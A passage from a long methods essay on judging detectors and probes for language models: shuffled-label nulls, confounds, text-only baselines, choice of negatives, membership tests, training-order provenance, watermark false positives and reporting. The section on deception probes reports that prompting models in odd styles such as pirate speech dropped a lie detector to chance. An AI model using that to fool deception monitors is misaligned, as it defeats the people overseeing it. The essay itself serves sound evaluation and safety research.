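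If the dementia patients came from one of these datasets and the healthy controls from the other, a "dementia detector" could get a perfect, highly significant score by recognising the dataset. Shuffling labels only within each dataset would change nothing, because everyone in a dataset would have the same label. The datasets differ in equipment, processing, population and diagnosis, so the test can't show which of these differences the probe uses.

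For seizure detection, labels could be shuffled within strata, with each patient as a stratum, because all 23 patients had recordings from both during and outside seizures. A probe using vectors from REVE, one of the five models, classified four-second segments from patients left out of training with an AUROC of 0.793. The study shuffled labels within each patient 100 times and refitted the whole pipeline each time, which gave a null AUROC of 0.502 ± 0.010. No shuffle reached 0.793, so p was 1/101, or 0.0099.

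A seizure can span several consecutive segments, so moving segments one at a time probably makes this null too narrow. Even if the correct null were five times as wide, 0.793 would be almost six standard deviations above its mean. It seems safe to conclude that the scores are related to seizures and that recognising the patient doesn't explain this.

The shuffle can't show that REVE's pretraining was worthwhile. REVE with random weights reached 0.691, and a classifier using hand-designed features reached 0.739. The 95% interval for REVE's advantage over that classifier is −0.004 to 0.112, so the two may be equally good. The shuffle also doesn't rule out a confound that accompanies seizures within each patient, such as muscle activity in the recording.

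### Baselines that read only the text

Wording has too many aspects to stratify, so researchers usually train a second classifier on the text alone and compare its performance with the probe's. A common choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give more weight to words found in few other texts.

These baselines can be hard to beat. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF detected sycophantic responses with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97, and activation probes added only 0.01 to 0.08. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a probe that classified questions by the kind of thinking they require was 90% accurate, which is 73 percentage points above guessing (16.7%) but 17 points above TF-IDF (73%).

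A baseline can also make a probe look better than it is. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to separate answers given under honest and deceptive instructions. The probes had AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000, which left hardly any room to improve. Their lead over a TF-IDF baseline grew from 0.442 in the smallest model to 0.522 in the largest. Kumar takes this as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways less visible in the text, but nearly all the growth came from the baseline, which fell from about 0.56 to 0.48.

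Kumar acknowledges that a baseline below 0.5 automatically inflates the gain. With 200 test answers per class, chance scores have a standard deviation of 0.029. All four baselines are within about two standard deviations of 0.5, so the trend may be noise. The baselines could also be low because the data split separates the honest and deceptive answers to the same question, like the split that pushed Yen's probe below chance on NQ-Swap. Counting baselines below 0.5 as 0.5 would remove the inflation but wouldn't recover wording cues that a bad split had hidden.

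The remedy is to build the baseline as carefully as the probe. It should use the same training and test examples, with paired texts kept together, and as many labels as are available. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF baseline for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. The baseline's input should also include everything that could have influenced the activations. Kumar's two conditions differ only in the system prompt, so a baseline given that prompt would have separated them almost perfectly.

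Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines, tested on the same folds. One baseline used the words of the question and another used numerical features of the text. A third added the subject area, and the fourth added both the subject area and the expected difficulty. In predicting refusals, the probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points more accurate in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, its lead of 2.2 points was within the variation between folds. Kazei adds that the probe was selected from 29 layers and the baseline from only four versions, so even a probe with no extra information would tend to come out slightly ahead.

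A stronger text classifier might match a probe that beats TF-IDF, because the probe's activations are computed from the prompt. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* found that its activation method detected sentiment with an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.83 for TF-IDF. It attributes the gap to phrases such as "not bad", which TF-IDF misclassifies because it relies on word counts, but which most text classifiers could learn.

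### When the confound is part of the concept

The main objection to holding a property fixed is that it can remove real signal. Insults are part of what makes a text toxic, so holding them fixed tests a toxicity detector on only the hardest part of its task. If lying makes a model write longer answers, length is evidence of lying, and a shuffle within length bands gives the detector no credit for using it.

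Chaibub Neto advises drawing a causal diagram before choosing what to hold fixed. Length is a confound if lies are longer because the researcher's prompts for lies asked for more detail. If lying itself produces the extra length, then length is a consequence of the concept, and holding it fixed answers a narrower question. The choice also depends on the claim being made. Age is useful to a doctor diagnosing Parkinson's disease, but Chaibub Neto counts it as a confound when the aim is to measure how much a classifier has learned about the disease itself. For a detector that people will use, the practical test is whether the association will still hold where they use it, and an association created by how somebody assembled the negative examples usually won't.

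Changing the property directly gives better evidence than a diagram. Kumar asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate or sarcastic, under both honest and deceptive instructions. In the largest model, the probe's mean AUROC was 0.485, so the probe had relied on cues that the style instructions overrode. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data, reached 0.983 on the other four, and concluded that narrow training data had caused the failure. But the second experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921, so most of the recovery seems to come from the change of layer.

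Whether to hold the instruction fixed while shuffling depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. In Kumar's data, between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers were apparently correct, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. In the two models where Kumar checked, the probe detected these answers as well as it detected actual lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. That is acceptable if the monitor is meant to flag models that are under instructions to deceive, since the instruction is the signal. But if it is meant to flag false answers, the instruction is a confound, and the evaluator should shuffle "true" and "false" labels only among answers given under the deceptive instruction, where both kinds occur.

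## Building the negative examples

A stratified shuffle needs strata that contain both classes, so it depends on the choice of negative examples. The negatives also affect the AUROC directly, because it measures how often a positive scores higher than a negative. The negative set is a kind of null because it represents the texts a detector would receive if the claimed property were absent.

Suppose a lie detector gives 50 lies an average score of 3.0. The table compares them with three sets of 50 negatives, assuming scores in every set are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

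| Negatives | Average score | AUROC | Distance from chance under label shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest replies to the same questions | 2.7 | 0.58 | 1.4 SD |
| Encyclopedia paragraphs | 0.5 | 0.96 | 8.0 SD |
| The same lies with their words scrambled | −2.0 | 1.00 | 8.6 SD |

Every row uses the same detector and the same lies, and shuffling the labels gives the same null, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.058. The high AUROCs are significant because the detector scores lies differently from encyclopedia paragraphs, but conversational replies are easy to tell apart from an encyclopedia. Scrambled text controls for the vocabulary of the lies, but any score that responds to fluent grammar will still separate the two. Of these negatives, only the honest replies test whether the detector responds to lying.

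### A detector of missing values

Negatives can also differ from positives in how the software processes them. Abrahao describes an out-of-distribution detector, meant to flag documents unlike those in a reference corpus, that had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97. It scored documents by the distances from their tokens to the centres of word clusters in activation space. But only about 500 frequent tokens had precomputed distances, and every other token received the same fallback value. The unfamiliar documents simply contained more tokens with the fallback value.

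Suppose a document's score is the average distance over its tokens. Covered tokens average 1.0 in both groups, and uncovered tokens get a fallback value of 2.0. If 30% of tokens are uncovered in familiar documents and 40% in unfamiliar ones, the average scores are 1.3 and 1.4. If the uncovered share has a standard deviation of five percentage points within each group, and nothing else varies, the AUROC is 0.92. Changing the fallback value to 1.0 gives every document the same score, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

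Abrahao found much the same on the real data. Changing the fallback value moved the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.97. Scoring only the covered tokens gave 0.36 to 0.45, so the distances the detector had actually measured did slightly worse than chance. Abrahao had already submitted a paper containing the original result, but withdrew it before review after an internal audit.

Counting uncommon words may help find unfamiliar documents, but it doesn't require a language model, and the original claim was about the geometry of activations. The same fault can occur wherever software fills in a default value, for example when a text is too short or a parser fails. An evaluator can check for it by using the share of missing values alone as a detector and by varying the default.

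### Membership tests that lose to a word count

Many membership tests use the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts a text well. To evaluate such a test, a researcher needs texts the model trained on (members) and similar texts it didn't train on (non-members). Developers of large models seldom set aside a random sample of non-members, so researchers usually collect non-members afterwards, often from a later period than the training data.

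In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" detectors that read the texts but never query a model. Some look for dates or telltale words and phrases, and others use word counts. A blind detector should have an AUROC of 0.5, but these beat the best published membership test on all eight datasets. The table shows four of the datasets.

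| Members | Non-members | Best published test | Blind detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia text from before March 2020 | Wikipedia text from after August 2023 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Scientific preprints from before July 2020 | Preprints from August 2020 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| All preprints in a training set | Preprints from the month after it ended | 0.678 | 0.723 |

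In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are pages about events after 2022. The best membership test identified 43% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. Checking whether a page mentioned any date from 2023 or later identified 52%, and a word-count classifier identified 95%.

Narrowing the gap in dates helps, but some difference remains even between preprints from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command from the paper template of a conference with a March deadline. Matching the two groups on average isn't enough either. LAION-MI, a dataset of captioned images, uses captions selected because a classifier could not easily separate members from non-members. By picking out some unusual members, Das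 and colleagues still caught 8.9% of all members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best membership test.

Some of these comparisons are less fair than they look, because the word-based detectors learned from labelled members and non-members, which many membership tests don't use. A lead of 0.003 on Wikipedia text therefore means little. The AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91 matter more, because detectors reached them with no access to the model. A membership test that scores in the same range may be detecting what the model memorized, the date of the text, or both, and shuffling the labels can't separate these explanations. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models with a clear split between training and test data, such as those trained on the Pile, a public collection of text.

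A random split also solves the statistical problem. If the training texts were chosen at random, members and non-members are exchangeable before training, so any systematic difference in the model's scores must come from training on the members.

### The null that a copyright owner can't sample

A random split can show that a membership test works on average, but a newspaper suing an AI company needs to show that a particular model trained on a particular article. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that membership tests can't provide this evidence for commercial models because nobody can establish the tests' false positive rate.

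They define the null hypothesis with a thought experiment. A developer collects a dataset containing the article, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. Under the null hypothesis, the developer removed it. For an article x and a test that accuses the developer whenever a statistic T falls in a region S,

false positive rate = Pr( T(f, x) is in S ), where f is a model trained on the data without x.

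The article is fixed, and the probability is over all the models that training without it could have produced. Estimating it would require retraining the model many times without the article. The newspaper doesn't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and wouldn't have the computing power even if it did.

Researchers usually estimate a different probability by testing the one available model on many texts it never saw. Zhang and colleagues show how much the two probabilities can differ. Suppose that half of all models trained without the article have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while the loss on every other unseen text is always 1. If we accuse the developer whenever the loss is below 0.5, we make no mistakes on the other texts. But if the developer hadn't trained on this article, we would still accuse them over it half the time.

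The example is artificial, but the practical substitutes also have problems. Texts written after training differ from the training texts in date and topic. Zhang and colleagues argue that removing these differences leaves a test that has little power and applies to few texts. Unpublished drafts of the same article seem closer to ideal, but other writers may have summarised and quoted the published version. A model trained on their texts might predict the published version better than the drafts without having trained on the published version itself.

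Researchers who train their own models can still use membership tests, since they can retrain without a text and measure the false positive rate. Publishers can also prepare evidence in advance. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it, then later rank the true number among all one billion possibilities by the model's loss. If the model's training was independent of the number, every rank was equally likely, so the probability that the true number is among the k numbers with the lowest loss is at most k in a billion.

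This is in effect a permutation test, in which the identifiers are exchangeable because the newspaper drew them at random. It works however the model was trained, because the probability comes only from the newspaper's draw. Instead of ranking a billion identifiers, the newspaper can draw 999 alternatives, and if the real one ranks first, p = 0.001. If other sites copied the article with its identifier, a rank near the top would show that the identifier reached the training data, but not by which route.

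Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. An owner can watermark the data before publishing it, or extract long passages from the model, on the assumption that the model would almost never reproduce them without training on them. None of the three kinds requires a set of comparable non-members.

### A null from the order of training

Model developers have a source of randomness that a newspaper lacks, because they usually shuffle their training data and can record the order. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this order to test whether one model derives from another. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. If Bob further trained Alice's model to build his own, Bob's model should assign slightly higher probabilities to the examples that Alice's model saw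 late in training.

If Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run, its probabilities can't be systematically related to her random training order, even if he trained on exactly the same texts. We therefore know the null distribution of the rank correlation between probability and order without collecting any negatives. When his model does depend on her run, the correlation is typically between 0.001 and 0.1, which is detectable with a large sample. With a million examples, the null has a standard deviation of 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations above zero.

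Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from the open Pythia and OLMo families, and p was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. They also had an unusually good negative example in two versions of Pythia-6.9B, which were trained on nearly the same texts in different orders. The probabilities from one version had almost no correlation with the other's training order. Comparing the models' outputs would be less reliable, because models trained independently on similar data can resemble each other more than a derived model resembles its parent.

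The test needs access to Bob's model. If Alice has only some text that he may have generated with it, she can repeat the last 1% to 10% of her training several times, reshuffling that part of the data each time. This gives copies that differ from her model only in the order of the late examples. She then computes

z = (log-likelihood of the text under her model − mean under the copies) / SD under the copies.

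The copies show how well the text would fit her model if it had no connection to her particular training run. Repeated training provides the kind of sample the newspaper couldn't obtain, although for a different claim. Every copy was trained on the same documents, so this test can't show whether a given document was among them.

In experiments with three-million-parameter models, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get approximate p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text. For OLMo 2, Kuditipudi and colleagues used existing versions trained on three shuffles of the same late training data, which left only two copies for comparison. With 640 tokens, the median p-values were 0.006 for the one-billion-parameter model and 0.0014 for the seven-billion-parameter model.

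These last p-values are much too small. They come from treating z as normally distributed, but two copies give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the text were unrelated to Alice's run, her model would be equally likely to rank first, second or third among the three, so an exact test couldn't give a p-value below 1/3. Even if the log-likelihoods are normal, the correct reference for two copies is a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives p-values of about 0.15 and 0.12. Kuditipudi and colleagues do acknowledge that with only two copies, the p-values are more volatile. The scores were usually well above zero, so the method probably works on these models, but showing that it works for a single text would require more copies.

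### A formula for unmarked text

Some watermark tests take their null from a formula instead of from examples. In a widely used scheme, a hash of the preceding token divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list at every step, and the generating model favours green tokens. The detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If G of a text's T tokens are green and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the score is

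z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If each token of unmarked text is green with probability γ, independently of the others, z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 should then flag 1% of unmarked texts.

In *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) checked this on 500 unwatermarked, model-generated texts in each of three languages. The last two columns show estimates of how many texts the detector would flag if the scores were normally distributed.

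| Language and model | Mean of z | SD of z | Flagged at 2.33 (should be 1%) | Flagged at 4 (should be 0.003%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Llama-3.2 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Chinese, Qwen-3 | 0.24 | 2.22 | 17% | 4.5% |
| Korean, HyperCLOVA | 0.03 | 2.95 | 22% | 9% |

For Chinese, the threshold of 2.33 is 2.09 above the mean, or only 0.94 standard deviations, and 17% of a normal distribution lies above that point. If unmarked essays scored like these texts, a university using this nominal 1% threshold would wrongly accuse about one writer in six.

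Park and colleagues attribute the wide spread to stronger dependence between tokens in Chinese and Korean. They may be right, but each language came from a different model, so the effect of the language can't be separated from that of the model. Their weighted version of the test has nearly the same spread, with a standard deviation of 2.19 for Chinese. They take this as confirmation that the weighted test is statistically valid, but it shows only that the weighting doesn't make the problem worse.

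Repetition is one way such dependence can arise. The hash gives the same pair of tokens the same colour every time, so a pair that occurs ten times is like one coin flip counted ten times. If the i-th distinct pair occurs cᵢ times, the standard deviation of z over all possible hash keys is

SD = √( Σcᵢ² / T ).

Suppose a text of 200 tokens has 100 pairs that occur once and ten pairs that occur ten times each. The squared counts sum to 1,100, and dividing by 200 gives a variance of 5.5, so the standard deviation of z is 2.35 instead of 1. The formula for z treats the text as 200 coin flips, but it has only 110, and ten of those are counted ten times each.

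The remedy is to count each distinct sequence once. In *ByteMark*, Wang and Li (2026) measured its effect with a watermark based on bytes, the units in which computers store text. Their detector uses a secret key, the byte itself and the bytes before it to give each byte a score between 0 and 1. If it keeps only the first occurrence of each combination of these bytes, the scores of unmarked text behave like independent random numbers, so the null distribution of their average is known exactly.

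Wang and Li tested this on human-written text, using five keys and 1,000 to 1,500 documents from each of five collections. Counting every occurrence gave a standard deviation of 1.33 for Chinese and 1.14 for German. Counting each combination once kept the standard deviation within 0.03 of 1 in all five collections. On the Chinese text, a threshold of 2 should flag 2.3% of documents. The detector flagged 5.1% when it counted every occurrence and 1.9% when it counted each combination once.

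The error grows at stricter thresholds. A threshold of 4 should flag 0.003% of documents, but counting every occurrence flagged 0.48% of the Chinese ones. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.33 would put only about 0.13% above 4, so a few very repetitive documents probably account for much of the excess. If the Chinese texts from Park and colleagues follow a similar pattern, 4.5% could underestimate false positives at that threshold. But Wang and Li used a different watermark and human text, so their result doesn't establish that repetition caused the standard deviation of 2.22.

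A theoretical null distribution that is too narrow can also inflate the AUROC. Suppose watermarked texts have a mean z-score of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.22. The AUROC is 0.95 if an evaluator draws the negative scores from the theoretical null instead of scoring real unmarked texts, but 0.88 if the negatives have the mean and standard deviation of the Chinese texts.

False positives also become more common when the verifier doesn't know which model wrote a text. Token-based detectors need the right tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so a verifier might try six and accept the highest score. If each test had a 1% false positive rate, six independent tests would flag almost 6% of unmarked texts. Wang and Li found that searching six tokenizers without correction produced a false positive rate close to that expected from independent tests. Testing each tokenizer at one-sixth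 of the intended false positive rate keeps the overall rate from exceeding the intended one, but the detector misses more marked texts.

### Choosing negatives

The best negatives come from the same pool as the positives, with the property assigned at random. For example, a researcher can randomly give each prompt an honest or a deceptive instruction, hold back random documents from training, or generate text from the same prompts with and without a watermark. If random assignment is impossible, the negatives should match the positives in source, period and format, so that they differ only in the claimed property. Negatives should also go through the same software as the positives, including its rules for truncating texts and filling in missing values.

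A blind detector is a useful check before running the real one. For a membership test, its AUROC should be close to 0.5. For a property that is visible in the text, such as toxicity, a text classifier should succeed, so the evaluator should instead check features that ought to be irrelevant, such as date, source, length and the share of missing values. If one of these separates the classes, collecting better negatives is usually preferable to matching on length or date in the finished dataset, because matching discards examples and corrects only for the features that were measured.

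Some negatives should be hard: they should closely resemble the positives but lack the property being detected. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often misclassify non-members that closely resemble a member. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of them were in its training data. A developer accused in court could point to these errors even if the test performed well on average.

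Hard negatives need a separate AUROC because a pooled figure can hide poor performance on them. The AUROC against a mixture of negatives is the average of the AUROCs against each kind, weighted by the number of negatives of that kind. If 900 ordinary negatives give 0.99 and 100 hard ones give 0.55, the pooled AUROC is 0.946, which looks excellent even though the detector does little better than chance on the cases most likely to cause a dispute.

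Using only hard negatives would also be misleading, since most texts given to a deployed detector will be ordinary. Hard negatives can also be so close to the positives that their labels are doubtful. If a model trained on an article, a copy with one word changed is technically a non-member, but few people would call flagging it a mistake. Before scoring any negatives, the evaluator therefore needs to decide how close to the positives they can be, and to report that rule with the separate results.

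## Testing the null and reporting the result

After choosing the negatives and the shuffle, an evaluator can test the null before comparing the detector with it. The quickest checks come first because they need only the null draws.

### Looking at the draws

She plots a histogram of the draws, marks the observed AUROC on it and counts the distinct values, because spikes and isolated bars are the usual signs of a collapsed null. Then she compares the mean of the draws with 0.5 and their standard deviation with the value from the formula. With 1,000 draws and 50 examples per class, sampling error seldom moves the mean by more than 0.004 or the standard deviation by more than 0.003. A mean of 0.52 or a standard deviation of 0.04 therefore has some cause other than sampling error, which may or may not be a fault.

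| Departure | Acceptable cause | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mean above 0.5 | Every shuffle repeats the choice of layer or sign, or keeps a confound fixed | Some draws still contain the effect, as after a short time shift |
| Mean below 0.5 | The real run and the shuffles both pool scores from separate folds | The shuffles reuse folds balanced for the real labels |
| Mean at 0.5 although the researcher reports the best layer | She chose the layer on separate data | The shuffles leave out the choice |
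| SD above the formula | The shuffle moves whole prompts or people | The draws use fewer examples than the real result |
| SD below the formula | Matched pairs, narrow strata, or ties in the detector's real scores | The ties occur only in the null draws |

Using fewer examples in the draws saves time. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) measures how similarly neural networks represent the same astronomical objects in different surveys. For its largest comparison, each shuffle used a fixed sample of 8,192 objects as queries, while the observed value used all 101,619. An AUROC null built from a tenth of the examples would be about three times too wide. That hides real signals but doesn't create false ones, so it is safer than a null that is too narrow.

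### Data with nothing to find

A procedure can be faulty even when its null distribution looks reasonable. The next check is to run the whole procedure many times on data known to contain no signal and collect a p-value from each run. If the procedure is sound, about 5% of the p-values fall below 0.05, half fall below 0.5, and so on. In 200 runs, about 10 should fall below 0.05, and any count from 4 to 16 is consistent with a sound procedure.

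*Excess Separability* recommends splitting the reference questions at random into two halves, treating one half as the suspect benchmark, and repeating this 20 times. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then checks whether the 20 p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This takes little compute and catches large errors, but 20 runs are too few to catch subtler ones. Even if the true false positive rate were 20%, four or more of the 20 p-values would fall below 0.05 only about 59% of the time.

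Random halves also have no confound, so they can't show whether the procedure corrects for one. An early version of the statistic in *Excess Separability* subtracted the accuracy of a classifier that used only surface features from the probe's accuracy. In simulations, the two sets of questions differed on the surface but the model had memorised neither. The test gave false positives 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. With more features to fit to the same questions, the surface classifier became less accurate, so subtracting its accuracy removed less of the surface difference. A test on random halves would probably have missed this problem, because they have no surface difference to remove.

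Better signal-free data therefore keep the confound and drop the signal. An evaluator worried about length can draw two groups of negatives, one longer than the other by about as much as real positives are longer than real negatives, and label the longer group positive. *Unread or Unenforced?* used undecodable encodings for the same purpose. On WildGuard, 3 of the 14 passed even the length-matched shuffle. If the encodings were independent, three or more would pass a sound 5% test only about 3% of the time. They share the same prompts, so that figure is rough, but it suggests that length was not the only confound.

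### A planted signal

A procedure that never reports anything also passes the signal-free check. In one simulator in *Excess Separability*, surface differences became harder to read in deeper layers. The uncorrected test gave no false positives there, but it also had no power to detect memorisation. After a correction for the fading surface signal, it detected a planted signal in 78% of simulations.

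If scores are normally distributed within each class, raising every positive's score by δ standard deviations gives an AUROC of Φ(δ/√2), so a shift of 0.36 gives 0.60. The table shows how often a sound test of a fixed detector should then reach p < 0.05.

| Planted AUROC | Found with 50 examples per class | Found with 500 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 22% | 86% |
| 0.60 | 53% | Over 99% |
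| 0.65 | 84% | Over 99% |
| 0.70 | 98% | Over 99% |

If the procedure detects a planted signal of 0.65 only 40% of the time with 50 examples per class, some step is losing signal. The evaluator can find that step by planting the signal at different points. Adding it to the scores tests only the shuffle and the p-value, while adding a small fixed vector to the positives' activations also tests the fitting and layer choice. A refitted probe will detect less than the table shows, because it has to learn the planted direction from limited data.

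The planted signal matters most for negative results. A researcher who reports that a model shows no sign of deception should also report how strong the planted signal had to be for her procedure to detect it.

### Why the p-value has a one in it

If b of m draws reach the observed AUROC, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why b/m, the share of draws that reach the observed value, is too small. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the observed value is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks among itself and the draws. It therefore ranks first with probability 1/(m + 1), and in that case b/m gives a p-value of zero.

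With 100 draws, rejecting whenever b/m is at most 0.05 means rejecting at six of the observed value's 101 possible ranks, a false positive rate of 5.9%. With 20 draws the rate is 9.5%. The error is much worse at strict thresholds. With 100 draws and a threshold of 0.001, the test still rejects a true null once in 101 times, about ten times too often. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have p-values of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them, because multiplying zero by 30,000 still gives zero.

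Hemerik and Goeman (2014) prove in *Exact testing with random permutations* that the corrected formula is valid when the allowed shuffles form a group, meaning that doing one allowed shuffle after another gives an allowed shuffle, and every allowed shuffle can be undone by another allowed one. Free shuffles, shuffles within strata, and circular shifts by multiples of 50 in a series of 1,000 points all meet this condition. Throwing out shuffles that look too much like the real labels breaks it and can make the test reject too often. The firm-data null also breaks it because it excluded short time shifts, so its p-values are approximate.

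### How many draws

With m draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). Phipson and Smyth point out that the corrected p-value is still valid with few draws, which only reduce the test's power. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used 100 draws at each layer and set the threshold at the 96th value in ascending order. A result that passes has at most four draws above it, so its p-value is at most 5/101, just under 0.05.

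Using few draws makes the p-value imprecise. If 0.04 of all possible shuffles reach the observed AUROC, two analysts using 200 draws and different random seeds could easily get p-values of 0.02 and 0.07. With 10,000 draws, both would get between about 0.036 and 0.044. Rerunning the test with 200 draws until the p-value falls below 0.05 is another choice made using the labels.

Testing more detectors or layers requires more draws, because with Holm's correction, k tests need at least 20k − 1 draws before any corrected p-value can reach 0.05. This is why *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* calls its shuffled-label null, with 100 draws for 21 layers, "uninformative". *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares deleting a chosen direction from a model's activations with deleting random ones. It used 500 draws for 8 tests, so a corrected p-value could be as low as 0.016. *Shared Geometry Is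 Not Shared Physics* used 9,999 draws for 175 curves, so its lowest possible corrected p-value was 0.0175.

For a detector with fixed scores, extra shuffles take little compute. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool that looks for informative features in nucleotide sequences, ranks each feature's values once and gets the rank sums for 100,000 shuffles from a single matrix multiplication. If R is the sum of the n1 positives' ranks, counting up from the lowest score, and n0 is the number of negatives, the AUROC is (R − n1(n1 + 1)/2)/(n1·n0). *SeqMaestro* raises the number of shuffles if the smallest possible p-value is too close to the threshold.

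Taking the highest AUROC over all layers within each shuffle leaves only one test, so 100 draws are again enough to reach 0.01. This works less well when the nulls differ in width, because the widest null then sets the threshold for every detector. The widths can differ, for example, when some detectors have more positives than others. For these cases, *SeqMaestro* offers the Westfall-Young method, which first converts each detector's draws to p-values and then keeps the smallest p-value from each shuffle. However, this method again needs many draws. With k independent detectors, roughly k of the m shuffles contain some detector's highest draw, so the smallest corrected p-value is again about k/m.

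### When standard deviations mislead

Reporting how many standard deviations an AUROC lies above chance is convenient when the null is close to normal, as it is for free shuffles with 50 examples per class, but many correct nulls are not. For example, choosing the sign on the test labels produces a folded null with a mean of 0.546, a standard deviation of 0.035 and a long upper tail. An AUROC of 0.65 is 3.0 standard deviations above that mean, which would give p = 0.0015 on a normal curve, but the true p-value is about 0.01.

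A detector that perfectly separates three lying prompts from two honest ones scores 1.73 standard deviations above 0.5. The normal approximation gives p = 0.04, but the exact p-value is 0.10.

Measuring a result in standard deviations can also understate how rare it is. When random directions are equally likely to have any AUROC from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.289. An AUROC of 0.99 is then only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, although just one random direction in a hundred scores that high. Counting how many random directions score at least as high as the result gives the right answer in all three cases.

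### What to report

A reader can judge a result if the paper gives the observed AUROC, the null's mean and 95% band, the excess over the null's mean, the unit shuffled, whatever the shuffle held fixed, and the choices that each shuffle repeated. This fits in a short paragraph. An invented example:

> The probe's AUROC was 0.70 on 50 lies and 50 honest replies, one reply per scenario. The null distribution came from 2,000 shuffles of the labels among scenarios, each repeating the fit and the choice among 32 layers. The shuffled AUROCs averaged 0.585, which is 0.115 below the probe's, and 95% of them fell between 0.50 and 0.68. Sixteen shuffles reached 0.70 (p = 0.008). The shuffles did not hold reply length fixed.

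Readers learn from the last sentence that length could still explain the result. The excess is useful for comparing detectors whose nulls have different centres, but it isn't what the AUROC would be without a confound.

For probes on small datasets, *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* also recommends reporting results for every layer, a matched control, and a probe trained directly on the test task, which shows how easy the task is.

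### An interval that excludes 0.5

Many papers report a confidence interval instead of a null and treat the result as significant if the interval lies above 0.5. The interval measures how much the AUROC would vary with other texts of the same kind, not what a detector without the claimed ability would score.

At layer 19, the probe in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* had an AUROC of 0.91, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.95. The whole interval is well above 0.5, but random directions reached 0.92 at the edge of their band. Layer 25 had an AUROC of 0.84, and its interval of 0.77 to 0.91 lies almost entirely inside the band. An interval around the AUROC of the best of 32 layers has a similar problem, because choosing the best layer has already raised that value.

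A result needs an interval as well as a null test. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* interprets a result only if the AUROC beats its null at p ≤ 0.05 and an interval that includes refitting lies above 0.5. The interval matters when pooling across folds has lowered the null below 0.5, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.50 may then beat its null even though it ranks positives above negatives no better than chance.

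### Significant and useless

With 10,000 examples per class, an AUROC of 0.507 is statistically significant, but a detector that weak has no practical use. Even a much higher AUROC can be of little use when false alarms must be rare. The relevant measure is then the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of positives the detector catches when its threshold flags only, say, 1% of negatives.

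Llorente-Saguer reports both measures for detectors of harmful prompts. The probe results are averages over 12 small models, and the other named detectors are safety classifiers that other groups released.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Probe optimised for AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Probe using the difference of class means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
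| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Detectors without training on harmful examples | 0.50 to 0.78 | Under 5%, with two exceptions |

The two probes differ by 0.007 in AUROC and by nine percentage points in the share they catch. When Llorente-Saguer applied a direction fitted on the base version of Gemma 3 to the instruction-tuned version, the AUROC was still 0.922, but the direction caught 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for one fitted on the tuned version.

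The detectors in the last row include random directions and perplexity. Llorente-Saguer reports that they catch fewer than 5% of harmful prompts on every model, although in the detailed results random directions catch 7.0% and 7.8% on two models. Shuffled labels would give about 1% and seldom more than 2.5%, so random directions are well above chance on those two models but still miss more than nine harmful prompts in ten. The sign flip described earlier also inflates their AUROCs.

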